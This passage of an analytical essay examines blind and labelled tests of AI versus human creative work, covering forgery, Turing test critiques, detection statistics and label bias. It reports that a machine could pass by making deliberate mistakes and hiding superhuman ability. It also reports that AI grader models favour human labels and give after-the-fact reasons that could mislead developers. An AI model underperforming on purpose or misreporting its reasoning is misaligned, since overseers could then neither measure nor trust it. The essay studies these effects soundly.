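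Poems fall somewhere between the apology and the manual. Read and Lantz both quote the AI imitation of Whitman that readers in Porter and Machery's study rated highest, and both think it is terrible. Its speaker feels "the beating of my heart", though no heart was beating. That hardly matters to someone who wants a cheerful verse for a greetings card. It matters a great deal to someone who reads Whitman to learn how one man saw the world. (Even she has to be careful, since human poets invent speakers all the time.)

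People seem to make a similar distinction. *The Mind in the Object* reports experiments that varied how an object was made and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. Human expression added value to symbolic objects, but not to functional or purely aesthetic ones. This suggests that a buyer who only wants something attractive for a waiting room may not care who made it.

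### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Once people learn who made a work, they can easily invent reasons to judge it differently. A reader who enjoyed a poem and then learns that a machine wrote it can say that it lacked intention, even when only her idea of what she ought to admire has changed. Defenders of blind tests suspect that this happens often, and they can cite the case of the art forger Han van Meegeren.

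Van Meegeren was a Dutch painter whom critics refused to take seriously. According to Dutton, he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for critics to praise it, then reveal that he had painted it. He ground his own lapis lazuli, used badger-hair brushes and worked out how to make new paint crack like old paint. When *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* went on show in Rotterdam in 1937, the leading authority Abraham Bredius called it "every inch a Vermeer" and praised its profound understanding of the Bible story. The forgery made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and produced more than a dozen others. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested him because one of his "Vermeers" had ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, and selling a national treasure to the enemy was a serious crime. He confessed to forgery instead, but some critics refused to believe him.

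Koestler's side can say that the name swayed Bredius, who found profound feeling in the same canvas that later critics found feeble. He believed he was looking at a Vermeer, so the episode resembles a test with a false label rather than a blind test, and it shows how far a label can mislead an expert. Had he seen the picture with no name attached, he might have noticed the flaws critics point out now, such as the limp hands and the light from no consistent source that Irvin lists.

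Dutton's side can reply that Bredius went wrong because he had false information about the painter, and that the remedy is accurate information. Vermeer developed a way of painting in the seventeenth century that van Meegeren imitated in the twentieth, and someone who doesn't know which of them painted a picture can't say what its painter achieved. Irvin adds that while experts believed the forgeries were real, they also mistook van Meegeren's habits for Vermeer's. Van Meegeren forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch too, so these painters seemed to share features that were really van Meegeren's. Dutton suspects that each accepted fake made the next one more plausible, even as the fakes got worse. This is a serious argument for recording who made a work, though it doesn't rule out temporarily hiding that record from a judge.

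Both sides also cite the later decline in the fakes' reputation as evidence. Sumner says that even a mediocre critic like himself can now easily tell them from real Vermeers, which sounds like an example of Goodman's trained eye. But Sumner knows which ones are fake, so his low opinion of them could be another effect of the label. Changing taste may also explain some of the decline. Irvin notes that the hollow eyes in the *Emmaus* look like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities, and that such features probably helped win over viewers at the time, who were too used to the fashion to notice it.

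Showing the *Emmaus* beside some early Vermeers, without the painters' names, to people who had never seen any of them would help separate these explanations. A tie would support Koestler's view of how much the name contributes. It wouldn't refute Dutton, who thought the *Emmaus* might well have deserved a place in a museum if someone had really painted it in the seventeenth century.

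## The case that resemblance to people is the wrong goal

Defenders and critics of blind tests disagree about what a judge should know, but both measure AI work against human work. Some researchers think that standard is a mistake, whether or not the work is labeled as human or AI. They would evaluate a system by how well it does its job, and they consider its resemblance to a person mostly irrelevant.

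In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) compare AI to flight. Early inventors often put beaks on their flying machines or tried to make the wings flap. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at the time, because nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. But progress sped up once engineers stopped copying birds and worked on lift, stability and control as separate problems. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, though they can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford say that disguising a computer's inhuman talents is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

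In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Stones and soap bubbles fail their test, but so do helicopters, bats and albatrosses. French thinks the Turing test has the same fault. He accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but says an intelligent machine could easily fail for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence.

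In French's examples, an interrogator asks both players to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. She has already asked a sample of people the same questions, and she decides that the player whose ratings are closer to theirs is the human. People find "Flugly" cute because it reminds them of words like "snugly" and "cuddly", and French thought a machine could acquire all those associations only by living as people do. He added that someone exactly like us but with eyes on their knees would experience bicycles and crowded hallways so differently that such questions would expose them too.

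As late as 2012, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future. He was wrong, at least about short conversations with ordinary judges, who rarely ask for ratings of made-up words such as "Flugblogs". But his complaint about the test still holds. Learning to rate such words as people do would make a machine seem more human, but it might not make the machine more useful unless its job was naming products such as cereals.

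### The ceiling argument

An interrogator can also identify a machine because it makes too few mistakes. Suppose people get 95% of certain sums right and a machine gets them all right. An interrogator who knows the answers sets 50 of these sums to a hidden player, who is equally likely to be a person or the machine. If the answers are independent, a person has about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right (0.95 to the 50th power). The interrogator can therefore guess "machine" after a perfect score and "person" after any other score, and be wrong about 4% of the time.

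To keep the interrogator from telling it apart from a person, the machine has to get about 95% of the sums right and make the sort of mistakes that people make. Any improvement beyond that makes it easier to detect. The ceiling argument is that being faster or more accurate than people makes a system fail a detection test.

Turing knew about this problem. He doesn't remark on the hidden player's slow, wrong addition in his sample exchange, so the error could be his own slip. But he later considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and replies that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. Deliberate mistakes are good strategy in the game, but nobody would want them in a calculator. French asks whether we need computers that misspell words and add numbers wrongly just to fool people.

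Developers have made programs seem more human by imitating people's typing mistakes and delays. Hayes and Ford describe a program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, by sometimes mistyping a word and then correcting it at human typing speed. In their Turing test, Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message according to its length and that of the previous message. Some Loebner judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

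A system that passes may still have superhuman abilities and be hiding them, as Turing's machine would be if it worked out the right sum before giving the wrong one, so the ceiling argument doesn't show that such a system lacks them. But a developer who uses the test score to decide what to build has a reason to put the pause and the wrong answer into the product.

### The inheritance argument

Suppose pharmacists misread one prescription in twenty. A machine that imitated them perfectly would also misread one in twenty. According to the inheritance argument, a developer who aims at perfect imitation is therefore aiming at a 5% error rate, even if a lower one is possible.

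If the pharmacist only has to answer yes or no, the developer can reduce errors by running three copies of the imitation and taking the majority answer. When each copy errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But the three copies together no longer behave like a pharmacist, and a judge who checked enough prescriptions could distinguish them from one by their higher accuracy.

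Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago to do all the work the Greeks were doing, including herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and draining blood from the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours. Brynjolfsson argues that most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and he says little about the bloodletting. But the bloodletting is the strongest example of the inheritance argument. A perfect imitation of a Greek physician would have bled its patients, and other physicians would have found nothing wrong with its work.

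The argument is about perfect imitation, so we can infer little from it about the error rate of a system that has only passed a test. Judges who can't recognise a misread prescription may fail to tell the pharmacist from a machine, whether it misreads one in ten or one in a hundred.

Matching people can also be well worth doing. Hayes and Ford ask why anyone would want a machine that passes for human, since there is no shortage of humans and we already know how to make more. Their argument is funny but not very convincing, because there may well be a shortage of pharmacists at three in the morning, and a machine exactly as good as a pharmacist would then be very useful.

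### Copying workers or helping them

Brynjolfsson worries mainly about who benefits from AI. He argues that when machines copy what workers do, employers can replace the workers, who lose both wages and bargaining power. The owners of the machines gain that power, and the workers can no longer insist on a share of the wealth. He calls this the Turing Trap. When machines help people do new things, people are still needed and keep their bargaining power. He wants more AI of this kind, though he accepts that human-like AI could also bring enormous benefits.

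Brynjolfsson thinks developers and businesses tend to copy human work because it is easier to plan. If people already do a task, a developer knows that it is possible and useful. A manager can swap a machine in for one task and easily compare the results before and after. American tax law also encourages copying by taxing income from labour more heavily than income from capital. His counterexample is Amazon, which changed how people find and buy books. Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, but that would have cut costs only a little.

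The "Turing Trap" argument counts less against blind tests than its name suggests, because a machine can take a person's job without passing for a person. Nobody would mistake a robot cashier for a human, for example. But a blind comparison with human work is possible only when people already do the task. A developer who chose projects by how they might score in such comparisons would pick the robot cashier over the online bookshop, because there is a human cashier to compare it with.

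### Shy, young and fond of slang

Jones and Bergen ran experiments that give some evidence of what a test of resemblance measures. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each participant played eight five-minute games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, and the typical conversation ran to eight messages.

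They tested GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and the rule-based ELIZA. All three language models received the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted, slangy young person. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human:

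| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, and mostly they could. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed as human significantly more often than chance in both groups. The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask about things a fellow student would know, such as campus lunch spots.

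Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. However, some of their most accurate verdicts relied on the witness's ignorance, as when one interrogator chose a witness as the human for not knowing something "that any AI should know". This fits the ceiling argument, since a model would have had to pretend to know less to fool these interrogators.

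### What the persona changed

Since the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it anything, the score must depend heavily on manner.

Hayes and Ford complained that Turing's game can't measure partial progress, and *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also calls it all or nothing. The scores in the table overcome that objection because they range from 21% to 73%. But the ranking is strange, since GPT-4o, a large language model, did no better than a chatbot from the 1960s. In an earlier experiment, interrogators who talked to one witness at a time judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but a score that can vary this much for one model is a poor guide to what the model can do.

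Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the pass. They point out that every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right, and playing a shy young person convincingly is a real ability. They also argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than half the people it competes against.

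This second argument is weaker. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts on seven models and kept the ones that worked best, but gave the human witnesses no such coaching. They concede that people might have matched the model if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old. Their explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their idea of a human, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. GPT-4.5's 73% also falls short of strict indistinguishability, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

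Later tests of typed conversation mostly had similar results. Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. The study didn't test the models without the persona, so it can't show whether newer models still need one. Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder for ChatGPT 5.2, but it met the passing standard they had set in advance.

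Speech seems harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, human judges were right about 73% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) interprets the results of typed tests as evidence only that models can seem generically human to strangers for a few minutes.

### Where there is no answer key

The best reply to Hayes and Ford starts from their own admission that copying birds made sense while nobody understood how flight worked. People are in a similar position with condolence letters. In 2012 French suggested that AI should instead try to discover and prove new theorems worth publishing, which works well as a goal because mathematicians can check a proof without asking whether it looks human. Nobody can check a condolence letter that way. The best letters people have written are the best guide available, so comparing AI's letters with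 those by people is a sensible place to start.

Resemblance is sometimes the only goal. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that researchers who model particular people mostly judge each model by how closely its survey answers and choices match the real person's. A model of a voter should reproduce her mistakes, so it is a worse model if its answers show more political knowledge than she has.

For most other work, an evaluator can still compare AI output with human output, but use a preference test, which asks judges which piece is better. If 80 of 100 judges prefer the AI's letter, the AI has done well, but in a detection test the same difference in quality might help them identify the machine. When Porter and Machery's readers rated unlabelled poems, the scoring allowed the AI poems to rate higher than the human ones. The ceiling argument is therefore a strong objection to making detection the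 target, but a weak objection to blind preference.

The inheritance argument is harder to answer, because the judges make mistakes too. Being better helps an AI win a preference test only if its judges recognise the improvement. If Greek physicians had compared two unlabelled treatment plans, they might well have preferred the one with bloodletting. To learn which plan was better, someone would have had to try both and compare how many patients recovered.

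## What a blind result establishes

A blind result describes how certain judges responded to certain works. What it shows about the AI depends on who the judges were, how many judgments they made, which works they saw and what the experimenter asked them to do.

The question an experimenter asks matters because people can recognise AI work and still like it better. van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, showed this with 50 pairs of pictures, each made up of a lesser-known painting by a famous artist and a picture in a similar style from OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They asked 127 students which picture in each pair they preferred, without mentioning AI. They told another 137 that a computer had made one picture in each pair and asked them to click on it.

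On average, the students choosing favourites picked the AI picture more than half the time (d = 0.48), and the students looking for the AI picture found it more than half the time (d = 0.31). Cohen's d is the gap between a group's average score and 50%, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of the first group picked the AI picture more than half the time, and about 62% of the second group did better than guessing. Both effects are modest, and the pictures were only 200 pixels wide.

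The AI pictures that students liked most also tended to be the easiest for other students to identify as AI (a correlation of 0.42 across the pairs). Brightness, contrast and visual complexity didn't explain this. So making these pictures harder to spot might also have made them less popular.

### Judges guess the origin anyway

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers say they suspect AI wrote the book, and leaves open whether these readers recognise AI writing or are mistaken. *Eyes can tell* (Zhou and Kawabata, 2023) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which viewers looked longer at paintings they believed were human-made, although they had trouble identifying the AI ones. Their ratings of the two kinds of painting didn't differ significantly.

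The AI Art Turing Test gives a much larger sample. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had also judged who made it. These people called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while people with other favourites called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone.

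The link was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. Few people took the AI picture *Ancient Gate* for human work, but those who liked it best did so more often (22%) than the rest (9%). Recognising famous paintings can't explain the pattern, because it was about as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), and equally strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before. It also held among people who said they mainly looked for errors, such as badly drawn hands.

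It also appeared at every level of opinion about AI art, from 24.8 points among the people who disliked it most to 16.6 among those who liked it most. When people in the most negative group chose an AI picture as their favourite, 80% of them believed a person had made it, compared with 56% in the most positive group. Much of that gap arose because the most negative group chose AI pictures that had also fooled more of the other respondents. When Chen and colleagues compared people with the same favourite, the gap fell from 24 points to 9.

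This is consistent with the finding that the best-liked DALL·E 2 pictures were the easiest to spot. Van Hees and colleagues compared one pair of pictures with another, while Chen and colleagues compared different people's reactions to the same picture. A picture can look like AI to most people and still look more human to people who love it than to people who don't.

In the online quiz, people named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen among those they already thought were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 readers rated each of ten unlabelled poems before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave its quality on a seven-point scale. The increase was almost the same for AI and human poems.

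### Four explanations, and why they matter

One of the four explanations Chen and colleagues discuss for the link is that people may enjoy a work more because they think a person made it. That fits the stronger link among people who dislike AI art. It also fits the poetry experiment, where telling readers that a named poet, not an AI, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. Readers without labels rated the poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-made, a similar difference.

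The influence may run the other way, with people reasoning that a work that moves them must have come from a person. Some readers gave reasons like this, and the link between liking a work and thinking a person made it persists among people who admire AI art. Something a viewer sees in a picture, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, could also make them both like it more and think it more likely that a person made it. Or people may want their two answers to agree. The data can't separate these explanations, and several could be true at once.

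An experiment could separate the first two explanations. People in a good mood tend to report being happier with life in general, unless someone points out what caused the mood. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, pointing out an unrelated cause of the pleasure should weaken the link between the pleasure and the belief. If the belief causes the pleasure, pointing out another cause should make little difference.

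Which explanation is right matters for a blind test, because unlabelled ratings include some of the label effect only if belief raises enjoyment.

Readers thought humans wrote 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems. They rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher. Even if that belief caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 0.05 points of the AI poems' average lead of 1.12, because readers held it six percentage points more often for AI poems. The readers' guesses therefore can't explain why they preferred the AI poems.

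The problem is much bigger when judges can tell which work is AI-generated despite the blinding. If readers had called 90% of the human poems human and only 10% of the AI poems human, the same calculation would give the human poems 0.71 points unrelated to their quality. An experimenter who reports a blind preference should therefore also report how well the judges could tell AI work from human work.

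### Working out d'

Sensitivity, or d', separates skill from a readiness to say "human" by combining two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of human-made items that judges call human, and F is the share of AI-made items that they call human. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In the AI Art Turing Test, people called 63% of the human pictures human and 42% of the AI pictures human. The corresponding z values are 0.33 and −0.20, so d', the difference between them, is about 0.53.

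The formula comes from a simple model of judging. Each picture gives the judge some impression of humanness, and the judge says "human" when the impression is strong enough. Human-made pictures give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from the two kinds of picture overlap a lot. d' is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A judge who accepts weaker impressions might call 84% of the human-made pictures human and 68% of the AI ones. That judge gets 58% of answers right instead of 60.5%, but d' is still about 0.53.

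The format of the test also affects the percentage. Under the same model, a judge with a d' of 0.53 would be right about 65% of the time when choosing between a human picture and an AI picture shown side by side. So the same judge can score 60% on single pictures and 65% on pairs.

Chen and colleagues found that people judged their favourite pictures to be human-made 87% of the time when a person had made them and 68% of the time when AI had. Among people with other favourites, the rates for the same pictures were 65% and 46%. Both rates were 22 points higher for favourites, so the gap between them stayed at 19 points. People were much more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, but they were barely better at telling whether a person had made it.

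### Fifty right out of a hundred

Suppose 100 judges each read one text and say whether a person or an AI wrote it, and exactly 50 are right. That looks like pure guessing. But the 95% confidence interval is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 50% ± 9.8 points

so the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. With so few judgments, an ordinary significance test is also likely to miss a small ability. If the true accuracy were 55%, the test would find no significant difference from chance more than four times in five. An experimenter who took each of those results as proof that the texts were indistinguishable would be wrong every time.

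To show that two things are nearly the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either side of 50%. They then claim equality only if a 90% confidence interval falls entirely between 45% and 55%. The number of judgments required is about

0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly claiming equality to 5%, and the 1.282 gives judges who are guessing an 80% chance of passing. Showing equality within one point instead of five would take 25 times as many judgments, or more than 21,000.

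The judgments also have to be independent. Ten answers from one person aren't independent, because that person's skill or blind spots affect all of them. And if a thousand people judge the same two poems, we learn a lot about those two poems but very little about AI poetry.

For *Can Humans Tell?*, for example, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who used a slider to rate how likely each news fragment was to be human or machine-written. The average scores for human and machine text didn't differ significantly (p = .38), and the paper concludes that people cannot tell them apart. It reports no equivalence test, though the averages might well have passed one, since the difference between them was tiny (Cohen's d = 0.04).

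A bigger problem is that about 98% of the fragments came from machines, so the comparison relies on few human-written texts. Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they were more familiar with fake news judged origin more accurately (r = .35), which would be surprising if everyone was guessing. Perhaps some of them could tell the difference, but when nearly every text comes from a machine, a suspicious person who keeps answering "machine" will also look accurate. Reporting d' for each group would have helped to distinguish skill from a tendency to answer "machine".

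### Thirty studies and one average

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), the largest recent summary of such tests, has similar problems. It reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices, which gave 34 estimates of human accuracy. Eight were significantly above 50% and one was significantly below. Ramos concludes that people in general don't reliably do better than chance.

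That leaves 25 estimates whose confidence intervals include 50%, and several came from very small panels. In one study, six athletes and coaches judged half-marathon training plans and were right 67% of the time. With six people, the interval runs from about 30% to 90%, so this is hardly evidence that athletes and coaches can't tell the difference.

In another study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified the AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. This doesn't count as significantly above chance either, because Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of raters, not the number of judgments. That is reasonable for a claim about raters in general, since two people are a tiny sample, but these two could clearly tell which statements were AI-written.

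Ramos also gives an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, for the seven studies of application statements and academic writing, but doesn't pool the results of all 30 studies. The average can't show whether most people had a slight ability to tell the difference or a few people were very good at it.

### A few good judges in a weak panel

Suppose 10% of judges identify the origin correctly 95% of the time and everyone else guesses. The average accuracy is

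0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 50% = 54.5%

If 10 of 100 people could identify AI text with 95% accuracy and the rest guessed, the overall result would usually look like guessing when each person judged only one text. But if each person judged 20 texts, the experimenter could easily find the skilled judges by looking at individual scores. A guesser gets 17 or more right about once in 800 attempts, while a judge with 95% accuracy does so 98% of the time.

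Such judges exist, at least for text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. The four who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5.

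The other five often used language models for writing or editing. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93% of the AI-written ones and rarely mistook a human-written article for AI. Across all 300 articles in the project, their majority vote was wrong only once. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which answers were right.

The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word and thought correct grammar was a sign of a human author. The experienced readers knew which words AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

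Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and Russell and colleagues were looking for people who had it. After one freelancer did extremely well in a trial, they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The skill can also fail when the model changes. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those from a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro. When Russell and colleagues had o1-pro disguise its style, this reader caught none. The other four mostly stayed accurate, so the majority vote didn't reveal the failure.

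Experience with AI output seems to be what helps people recognize it. Ordinary training helps much less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which it raised accuracy to only about 55%. Van Hees and colleagues found no significant link between students' art experience and their accuracy in judging pictures.

*Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) compared three groups with different amounts of art education, and only the group with some art background did significantly better than chance. The study also shows that an average can hide differences between items. The 356 participants saw six pairs of paintings and picked out the AI version 54.9% of the time, but they did better than chance on three pairs, no better than chance on one, and worse than chance on two. In one of the last two pairs, 67% took the human painting for the AI one, so people plainly saw a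 difference and misread it. With six different pairs, the average could easily have been well above or below 50%.

### Who chose the items

Alexander's quiz couldn't show how much his choice of pictures had lowered people's scores. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measured the effect of such choices. The researchers generated more than 3,000 images of people and put the 450 most realistic ones online, mixed with 149 real photographs. Even with this selection, visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs.

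For the second stage, they took 39 of their hand-picked images and reran each prompt at least 11 times, keeping every result. The hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. The effect was greatest for the most convincing hand-picked images, which visitors had spotted only 30% to 50% of the time. Accuracy on unselected images from the same prompts was 31 percentage points higher. The generator and prompts were the same, so the added realism came from the person choosing the images.

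Suppose each image from a generator has a 30% chance of looking real. Someone who generates ten and keeps the best has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does. A test of hand-picked images is a fair guide to what that person can produce, but a poor one to what people will see in an app that always shows the first image, since 70% of those images will look fake.

Study titles are often broader than the choice of test items justifies. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports 54% accuracy among 165 people. The test used 120 images that Pavão describes as difficult cases, including carefully chosen pictures from the generator Midjourney. The result shows that people struggle with difficult cases. In the larger experiment, which also used selected images, visitors were right about three-quarters of the time.

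Viewing time also affects the result. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, participants correctly identified 72% of AI images after seeing them for one second and 82% after 20 seconds. A one-second test may suit pictures that people scroll past, but not a photograph that a newspaper editor is checking.

### If the two really were the same

All these problems concern the gap between a test result and true indistinguishability. True indistinguishability would be very valuable if a developer could achieve it.

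Suppose people and an AI are each asked to write a condolence letter. For any set of possible letters, there is some probability that a person's letter is in the set and some probability that the AI's is. The total variation distance in Schnell's formula, t, is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. If 10% of the people's letters contain a joke and 4% of the AI's do, t is at least 0.06.

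Now score every letter from 0 to 1 in any way at all. The score could record whether the letter is kind, whether its facts are right, or how much it comforts the average reader. Then

|average score of AI letters − average score of human letters| ≤ t

The extra probability of all the letters that the AI writes more often than people do adds up to t. The AI must write other letters less often, and those shortfalls also add up to t, because each set of probabilities sums to 1. The AI's average score gains the most, exactly t, if every letter it overproduces scores 1 and every letter it underproduces scores 0. Reversing those scores gives the largest possible loss, which is also t.

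If t is 0.02 and 40% of human letters comfort the reader, then between 38% and 42% of the AI's letters do. The same limit applies to every score, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which ones will matter. This is the best argument for making indistinguishability a goal.

The guarantee has limits even in this ideal case. It covers only scores with a fixed maximum, so it doesn't limit how much money a bad letter might cost. It concerns averages, so rare harmful outputs are possible even when t is small. The score must depend only on the letter's text, so it can't reflect whether the sender was sorry. The guarantee also limits how much better the AI can be, since its average score can't exceed people's by more than t.

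### Why a panel can't show that t is small

An ordinary panel can show that t is large, but not that it is small. By Schnell's formula, any judge must be wrong at least ½ × (1 − t) of the time. So if a panel is right a share *a* of the time on equal numbers of human and AI items, t must be at least 2*a* − 1. The 63% and 42% rates from the AI Art Turing Test mean that t was at least about 0.21 for those pictures. A panel that scores 50% shows only that t is at least zero, which is true of any two sources.

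*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains that human judges can miss large differences because they know roughly what people write but not what the model can't write. Suppose people choose evenly among a thousand good sentences, and a model always produces the same one of them. The distance t is 0.999, almost the maximum. But a judge who sees one sentence at a time and doesn't know that the model repeats itself can only guess, because every sentence is one a person could have written. Showing judges many outputs from the same source would reveal the repetition, but Hashimoto and colleagues note that this is expensive.

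They found a milder version of this in a system that wrote headlines for news stories. They set the system to favour likely words, which made its headlines look better but less varied. A classifier that used only human ratings of how typical each headline was made mistakes 46% of the time, close to guessing, so the headlines nearly passed on that evidence. When they added the probability the system gave to each headline, the error rate fell to 13%. By the formula above, t is at least 0.74.

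Today's AI models can find differences in text that many people miss. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon one document at a time from a large collection of essays, news, fiction and other writing. It identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. For that collection, t is therefore about 0.97 or more, although readers like Russell and colleagues' four inexperienced freelancers might well have had to guess on much of it.

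A later judge can also distinguish texts that an earlier one could not. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone relying on GPT-4o as the judge would have concluded that human and AI prose were nearly indistinguishable. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, was right 94% of the time on the same sample.

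However, a large t doesn't show that the AI's work is worse. The bound limits how far apart the two average scores can be, but the actual gap may be much smaller. If an AI's condolence letters were just like people's except that every one contained the word "testament", a detector could identify nearly all of them, but the letters might comfort readers just as well.

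## How much disclosure changes ratings

When Haverals and Martin compared GPT-4 with Queneau, people's choices differed by 13.7 percentage points between true and reversed labels. The labels therefore determined at least about 14 in every 100 choices. The number could be higher, because anyone drawn to the AI label cancels out someone drawn to the human one.

Compared with no labels, GPT-4's passage lost 7.5 points with true labels and gained 6.2 with reversed labels. The effect is modest, but so was GPT-4's lead, and true labels were enough to remove it. Labels also cut the time people took to reach a verdict from 116 seconds to about 90, perhaps because they had less to work out.

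### When the judge is an AI model

Developers often use AI models to grade other models' writing, so it matters whether labels sway these judges too. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 AI models. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose GPT-4's passage:

| Judges | True labels | No labels | Reversed labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
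| 13 AI models | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Labels swayed all 13 models more than they swayed people on average. When Haverals and Martin called the machine "an award-winning AI", the bias stayed about the same size. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages by AI models, and the label effect was 25.8 points. Each model saw the same pairs under true and reversed labels, and the models switched their choice of passage in 32.5% of pairs. Since the net effect was 25.8 points, they must have chosen whichever passage was labeled human in about 29% of pairs and whichever was labeled AI in about 3%.

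The models also gave short reasons for their choices, and these often reversed when the labels did. With true labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney passage in 9 of 39 runs, and one model called it "standard English with occasional slang". With reversed labels, they chose it in 35 of 39 runs, and the same model found it "more natural and less forced".

One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter *e*, but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this attempt 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. Among people, the share who chose it fell from 39% to 18%. Only about 30 people saw the exercise under each set of labels, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them forgive the mistakes.

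The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how they chose. Each reason sounds sensible on its own, so the reasons could still mislead a developer who reads them to check that a grader is fair. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models absorbed the bias from human writing and from training that rewards them for matching human preferences, but they didn't test this. Deleting the labels before grading may not fully remove the bias, since Desai and colleagues found that the best recent models can usually recognise AI prose without a label.

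### Thirty pictures, all made by AI

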